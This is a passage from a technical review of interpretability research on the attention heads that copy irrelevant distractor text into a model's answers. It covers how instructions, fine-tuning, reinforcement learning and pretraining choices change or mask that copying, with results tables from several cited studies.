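Suppose the entrainment of "Tokyo" is 3 logits both with no instruction and with the spelling instruction. If the ignore instruction lowers it to 0.5, and the heads attend less to "Tokyo" and write less toward it, the instruction has reduced the copying. If the entrainment stays at 3 while "Beijing" gains 4 logits, the instruction has only masked the copying.

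The third step should include attention from the words of the question as well as from the final "is". In Qwen2.5-VL, the position that produces the answer paid little attention to any image. But when Huynh and colleagues blocked attention from the text to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17, they corrected 47% of the errors those images had caused. A distractor can thus affect the answer through the words of the question, and measuring attention only from the last position would miss this.

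The test needs a model that follows instructions. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B would be a natural choice, because Liu and Chu have already searched it for shared entrainment heads. The test should also include harder questions, such as the colors of fruits, because accuracy on capitals is so high that an instruction could improve it only slightly.

To test the third explanation, researchers could let the model reason in writing before it answers. If it writes that the sentence about Japan is irrelevant, they could delete that remark and have the model continue from the edited text. In other runs, they would need to delete an unrelated remark of similar length, in case any deletion disrupts the answer. If "Tokyo" becomes more likely only when they delete the remark about Japan, that remark was helping to keep "Tokyo" out of the answer.

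## Does fine-tuning remove the copying circuit or change how it is used?

Unlike an instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could remove the heads that copy distractors, or at least stop them from reading "Tokyo" in the sentence about Japan. It could also leave those heads alone and strengthen whatever supports "Beijing". Or it could change earlier layers, so that the same heads behave differently because they receive different information, even though their own weights have hardly changed. Better answers after training are consistent with any of these possibilities.

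### Tests for changed weights

One test is to replace the weights of chosen heads in the fine-tuned model with their weights from the base model. If the fine-tuned model stopped copying "Tokyo" because training changed those heads, restoring their old weights should bring the copying back. If it doesn't, the important change is probably elsewhere. However, the restored heads still get their input from the fine-tuned model's other layers, so they may not behave as they did in the base model.

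Another test is activation patching across models. Ordinary patching compares two prompts in one model, while this version runs two models on the same prompt and copies a head's output or attention pattern from one to the other. It captures changes in the head's input as well as its weights. Prakash and colleagues used the method in 2024 to study how models keep track of entities in a text. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025), they found that fine-tuning on code, mathematics and instructions strengthened a mechanism the model already had.

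Researchers can also retrain the fine-tuned model on its original task and measure how quickly the old behavior returns. If it returns much faster than a new model learns it, some of the old mechanism has probably survived.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used retraining and several other tests on small models in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. In one experiment, they wrote the original mechanism into the weights as a program, so they knew exactly what it was. The program counted the a's in a string, and every position in the string attended to the a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's instead. In some of the training data, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount, so the model could get the right answer on those examples by counting a's and adding that amount.

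The tuned model kept attending to the a's unless the learning rate was larger and the training data lacked the shortcut. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small step that training adds on top of an old mechanism. Other models had learned to count through ordinary training. After they were fine-tuned at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of their old ability.

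They also fine-tuned small story-writing models to stop producing plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of the stories had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in training. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

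If fine-tuning against distractors worked in the same way, the heads would still read "Tokyo" and a later component would correct for it. The training would have masked the copying, and a little more training on something else might undo the correction.

### Copying before and after instruction tuning

Liu and Chu made the most direct comparison for distractors, testing base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The distractor was a true fact of the same kind as the question, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. In the table, arrows go from the base version to the tuned one. The accuracy columns give the drop in percentage points caused by the distractor, and entrainment is the increase in the distractor sentence's log-probability per token.

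| Model | Accuracy lost, first test | Accuracy lost, second test | Entrainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.4 → 6.6 | 53.7 → 9.2 | 2.42 → 2.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 → 6.2 | 19.6 → 5.1 | 2.11 → 2.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.9 → −0.6 | 14.1 → −0.7 | 1.67 → 1.48 |

(A negative loss is a gain.) The first accuracy test used different prompts from the entrainment measurements, so its figures can't be matched to them exactly. The second test was part of the same experiment as those measurements and shows the same pattern. In that test, the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B lost about three-quarters less accuracy than the base version, but its entrainment was practically the same, with the distractor sentence's tokens becoming about eight times as probable in both versions.

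One would expect this if tuning had masked the copying rather than removed it. But the entrainment procedure supplies the beginning of the distractor sentence, and a tuned model might be just as good at continuing a repetition yet much less likely to start one. The score would then stay the same even though tuning had made the model less likely to copy the distractor into its answer.

It is also unclear how much of the base models' accuracy loss came from copying. The base version of Gemma-2-9B lost 49.4 points of accuracy when given a true but irrelevant fact, but only 27.8 points when given a false answer to the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France". If copying caused most of the errors, the false statement should have done at least as much harm, because it also contains "France" and links it to Tokyo. A base model may instead continue the text after the extra sentence without answering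 the question. Instruction tuning would correct that failure even if it had no effect on copying.

Switching heads off gives better evidence that copying survives fine-tuning. In the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the shared entrainment heads raised accuracy with the distractor from 77.7% to 82.2%, close to the 82.8% scored without a distractor. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. In the tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, the shared heads made a difference of 5.4 points. Some heads in these tuned models therefore still promote the distractor sentence, and they seem to cause much of the remaining loss in accuracy. Liu and Chu searched for heads in each version separately, so the result doesn't show whether the same heads did this before tuning.

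Tuning helped less when the added text was an opinion on another subject. Averaged across context types, the share of answers that kept their original position rose from 73% to 80% in Mistral-7B, hardly changed in Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 77% to 71% in Gemma-2-9B.

All of these models had general instruction tuning, which did not target distractors, so any improvement was a by-product of learning to answer users' requests.

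### The heads behind multiple-choice cues

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed a set of heads through several stages of training. They used multiple-choice questions with a cue, which is added text that points to one wrong option without giving real evidence for it. Their four main types of cue were:

- a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is B"
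- a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- an earlier example that shows the same question with a wrong answer

The third type is the closest to a distractor. If the question asked for the capital of China and "Tokyo" was one of the options, the cue might be a sentence about the Tokyo Olympics. Even this differs from a neutral distractor like "Computers are useful", because it draws attention to one of the options. The other types also give the model some reason to change its answer, since a user's opinion about the question, unlike a stray sentence, is relevant to it.

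Gupta and colleagues looked for attention heads that make a model switch from the right answer to the cued one. They replaced a head's output at the last position with its output from the same question without the cue, then checked whether the model returned to the right answer. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the outputs of the top eight heads undid 69% to 92% of the switches across the four cue types. Replacing the outputs of random sets of eight heads undid at most 8%.

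Irrelevant facts seem to work through the same heads as the other cues. When Gupta and colleagues chose the heads using only the other three cue types, intervening on those heads still undid 81% of the switches caused by irrelevant facts in Llama-3.1-8B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread across more heads, and intervening on the top eight undid only 44% of the switches across all cue types.

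These heads may be specific to multiple choice, where the model only has to output a letter. Gupta and colleagues also gave models open trivia questions along with a user's mistaken belief about the answer. On these questions, replacing the heads' outputs undid only 16% of the switches in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, where replacing the outputs of random heads undid almost as many. It is therefore uncertain whether the same heads help copy "Tokyo" into a free-form answer.

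### Did tuning create these heads?

Gupta and colleagues tested this by copying weights between models. They took a version of Tulu-3-8B, which other developers had trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, and replaced the query and output weights in six of its attention heads with the base model's. (Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights help determine what it writes.) On a set of questions chosen because a related model had followed the cue, Tulu-3-8B picked the cued answer 80% of the time before the change. It picked the cued answer 81–82% of the time with the base model's weights in these heads or in one whole attention layer. Training had therefore not made the model follow cues by changing those weights.

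Copying in the other direction, from the tuned model to the base model, located some of the important changes. In chat format, the base model picked the cued answer on 21% of the test questions. This rose to 90% when Gupta and colleagues gave it the tuned model's first 12 layers, and to 57% when they copied only the multilayer perceptrons of the first two layers. The tuned early layers apparently process the input in a way that activates heads the base model already had. Gupta and colleagues conclude only that post-training did not build the circuit. It may still have changed the heads in ways that these copies did not test.

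The prompt's format also affects any comparison between base and tuned models. A chat template marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant, and base models often can't answer questions in that format at all. A model that rarely gives the right answer has few right answers to abandon. On questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue, Llama-3.1-8B switched to the cued answer at these rates:

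| Format | Base | Instruction-tuned | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0% | 48% | 40 |
| Plain text | 75% | 58% | 173 |

In plain text, which both versions can read, the tuned model followed cues less often than the untuned version, even though the chat results make it look as if tuning taught it to follow them. Three other models among the six that Gupta and colleagues compared also followed cues less often after tuning, by a statistically significant margin. The direction agrees with Liu and Chu's finding that distractors reduce accuracy less in tuned models.

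### Two hundred examples

If the heads already exist in the base model, a little training might be enough to make them work in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering users. None contained a cue. On questions where the instruction-tuned Llama had followed a cue, the newly trained models picked the cued answer 86–94% of the time. A model that had learned from 939,000 examples did so 80% of the time. (The rates would be lower on unselected questions.)

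The eight heads found in the instruction-tuned Llama undid 54% to 73% of the new models' switches, while random heads undid at most 3%. This is strong evidence that the brief training used existing heads, since 200 examples unrelated to cues could hardly have built the same circuit from scratch. Even training on 200 examples of computer code had a similar effect on cue-following, although the eight heads accounted for less of it.

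Part of the effect required no training. The base model began to follow cues in chat format when Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary turns of conversation before the question. It switched its answer on 19 of the 41 questions that it could answer correctly without the cue. When the same text appeared without the user and assistant markers, it switched none of its answers. The weights were identical in both cases, so the prompt's format must have changed how the model used its existing heads.

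Gupta and colleagues group their results with several earlier studies in which fine-tuning strengthened, wrapped or bypassed mechanisms the model already had. One of these, by Gupta and Gupta (2026), is about context grounding, the ability to base an answer on supplied text. Its title attributes the gains from three training methods to "pre-existing machinery".

### What reinforcement learning changes

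Developers often finish a model's training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, another open series of models, have public versions from just before and just after this stage. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option in each version. This effect was larger after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons, 11 of them statistically significant. When the cue was an irrelevant fact, the effect grew by 3.2 percentage points in Tulu-3-8B. In OLMo-2, it grew by 7.8 points at 7 billion parameters and 5.5 at 32 billion, but fell by 0.2 at 13 billion.

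Tuning can therefore make a model either more or less sensitive to irrelevant text. The training recipe also affects this sensitivity. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the final Tulu-3-8B share a base model, but cues raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 points less in Meta's version.

To find out how reinforcement learning strengthened the effect, Gupta and colleagues ran the earlier version of each model with the attention patterns of the later one, and the reverse. They did this in only six middle layers, just before the layers whose heads attend most to the cued letter. They then calculated how far the swap moved one version towards the other:

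> share moved = (cue effect with the swap − cue effect before) / (other version's cue effect − cue effect before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cue raises the probability of the wrong answer by 20 points in the earlier version and 30 in the later one. If the cue raises it by 26.5 points when the earlier version uses the later version's attention patterns, the swap has closed 65% of the 10-point gap.

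When the cues were suggested answers, the swap moved Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B 61% to 73% of the way in both directions. A change in where heads in these layers attend therefore accounts for most of the added sensitivity. In OLMo-2-7B, swapping only the queries, which determine what a head looks for, moved the effect more than halfway.

In the first control experiment with Tulu-3-8B, some random sets of layers moved the effect as far as the chosen six, but these sets included a layer that contains one of the circuit's most important heads. For each model, Gupta and colleagues then tested 20 new random sets that left out the circuit's layers, and each moved the effect by less than 30%. They also got shares of 48% to 78% in three of four tests with two other kinds of cue. They did not run the swap with irrelevant facts, so its results apply to distractors only by analogy.

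Weakening attention to the cue reduces its harm when it is misleading, but also removes much of its benefit when it points to the right answer. In Gemma-2-2B, cutting the attention weights on the cue to a tenth of their size, before the head's weights are scaled to add up to one, removed 75% of the harm and 76% of the benefit. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, it removed 85% of the harm and 60% of the benefit. An earlier section described the same problem with medical questions, where switching off heads linked to distraction also reduced the benefit of a correct hint. Training that only reduced attention to extra text would have the same drawback, because the model needs to distinguish helpful text from irrelevant text.

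### When training does change the heads

Chhabra and colleagues found larger changes in GPT-2 small's name circuit, which copies "Mary" rather than the repeated name "John". They fine-tuned the model on sentences that ended with a random name that hadn't appeared earlier in the sentence, so copying a name from the prompt was always wrong.

After three passes through this data, the name movers could no longer copy "Mary" as they normally do. Chhabra and colleagues traced the change to the inhibition heads, which had previously steered the name movers away from "John" and now steered them away from both names. For one such sentence, the model still answered correctly despite the broken mechanism, giving "Mary" a logit of 21.70 and "Elizabeth" 21.40.

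In another experiment, the correct ending was always the repeated name, "John". After five passes, the average lead of "Mary" over "John" fell from 3.55 to −11.06 logits. The name movers now promoted "John", and the heads that had lowered the logit of "Mary" now lowered that of "John", even though this worked against the new task.

Fine-tuning can change what copying heads do, at least in a small model when the training data consistently penalizes their usual behavior. General instruction tuning doesn't target this behavior, and its data still rewards ordinary copying. This difference may explain why Gupta and colleagues found so little change in the weights they tested.

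The same experiments show that fast recovery during retraining doesn't prove the circuit had stayed intact. When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the damaged models on the original sentences, the heads soon returned to their old roles, and some performed them more strongly than before. Fast recovery may only mean that the changed weights were still close to the old solution. Researchers therefore need to examine the heads before retraining as well as measure how quickly the behavior comes back.

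Training can also bring new heads into a circuit. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the ordinary version of the task, the right name's lead rose to 11.56 logits after three passes. Heads outside the original circuit contributed about 2.2 of those logits. One of the circuit's backup heads also became a name mover, and its contribution to the right name rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. A list of entrainment heads from a base model could become outdated in the same way. Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss the pitfalls of locating mechanisms only once, and their paper's title compares using such lists after further training to navigating by old maps.

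### Training on problems with distractors

The studies discussed so far either used general training or trained a model against copying of every kind. Yang and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, to solve problems that contained distractors. They used 30,000 GSM-DC problems of up to 15 steps and trained separate copies of the model on problems with no distractors, a few, more, many, or a mixture. For two-step problems, "a few" meant at most two and "many" meant at least five. The table shows step accuracy on new problems of the same lengths. A solution counts as correct only if every equation is right and it includes no unnecessary quantities.

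| Distractors in training | Tested with distractors | Tested without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% |
| A few | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| More | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| Mixture | 73.2% | 78.1% |

Adding distractors to the test lowered accuracy by 46 points for the model trained without them, but by about 4 points for the model trained with many. The model trained with many was also as accurate as before on problems without distractors. Training with few distractors also made the drop small, but partly because it lowered accuracy on problems without them.

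Training with distractors improved the choice of quantities and also reduced errors that didn't involve the distractor's numbers. Among solutions that followed the right path in problems with distractors, all the arithmetic was correct about 87% of the time for the model trained without distractors and 98% for one trained with them.

It is less clear how far this skill extends, because the same program generated the training and test problems, and the distractors in both followed the same sentence patterns. The model may have learned a general method for working out which quantities matter, or it may have learned regularities of this program. On problems of 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, the model trained with many distractors scored only 18.6% with distractors and 19.9% without, so length was a much bigger obstacle there than irrelevant text. A test with ordinary stories, like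 the one about Elsa and Anna's apples, would better show how well the training transfers.

Yang and colleagues scored written solutions and did not measure the attention heads, so it is unclear whether the trained model stopped reading the irrelevant quantities or still reads them and leaves them out of its solution. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could find the entrainment heads before training and check what the same heads write afterwards. They would also have to repeat the search after training, in case other heads had taken over the copying.

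One of their additions did not change the trained model's weights. They trained a second model to score partial solutions and used it to guide a search, in which the first model proposed several next steps and the search continued from the best ones. This raised the score on the longer problems with distractors from 18.6% to 24.2% for the model trained with many distractors. If the first model copies distractors, it still does so during the search, which hides the copying by discarding some of the affected solutions.

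Researchers have also trained models for tasks with retrieved documents. Liu and Chu cite 2023 work by Yoran and colleagues on making such models robust to irrelevant context. A better answer would also not show whether the model's heads had stopped attending to the irrelevant document.

### Removing unrelated text from pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from the circuits formed in pretraining, so another approach is to change pretraining. Developers usually join unrelated documents into long sequences to use their computers efficiently. If a recipe follows a piece of code, the model's attention heads can attend to the code while the model learns to predict the recipe.

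Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some in the usual way and others so that each token could attend only to earlier tokens of its own document. Both groups learned from the same 150 billion tokens, and blocking attention between documents made training about 4% slower.

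The models with blocked attention made better use of context afterwards. With sequences of about 8,000 tokens, they averaged 33.2% on six tests of reading and answering from documents, compared with 29.6% for models trained the ordinary way. In another test, where only one of 30 documents contained the answer, they did better than the ordinary models when that document was at the beginning or in the middle.

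Zhao and colleagues also placed 256 tokens of an unrelated document before another document and measured attention. At the 256th token of the second document, models trained without blocked attention still gave the unrelated text about half of their attention, averaged over heads and layers. Some of this attention may have been harmless, because the unrelated text included the start of the sequence, where heads tend to put unused attention. But models trained with blocked attention gave the unrelated text less attention under the same conditions.

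This seems to conflict with the GSM-DC results, where seeing more irrelevant text in training made a model better at ignoring it. Exposure to irrelevant text may help only when the training signal makes its irrelevance clear. A GSM-DC problem mixes relevant and irrelevant sentences, and the worked solution shows which ones to use. In ordinary pretraining, the unrelated document is also in the context, but the next word doesn't indicate which earlier text the model should have used. This explanation is tentative because the models and tests were also very different.

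Evidence that training changed how a model uses its prompt should include changes in behavior as well as attention. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to make its attention differ as much as possible between prompts with correctly labeled examples and prompts with shuffled labels. Their measure of this difference rose from 0.516 to 1.413, close to its maximum of √2 (about 1.414). If the model had learned to use the examples better, correct labels should have given it a clear advantage, but on a question-answering test it scored 1 point lower with correct labels than with shuffled ones. Its attention heads had learned to attend to formatting and the text of the examples rather than the labels.

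The advantage of correct labels did appear on an easier test, at 35 points, compared with 31 before fine-tuning. He and Hu also trained directly on the attention measure, which encourages a model to raise it by any available means. Zhao and colleagues did not, so their attention results are less open to this problem, and the better test scores support those results. But they measured how much attention unrelated text received, not how often its words appeared in answers.
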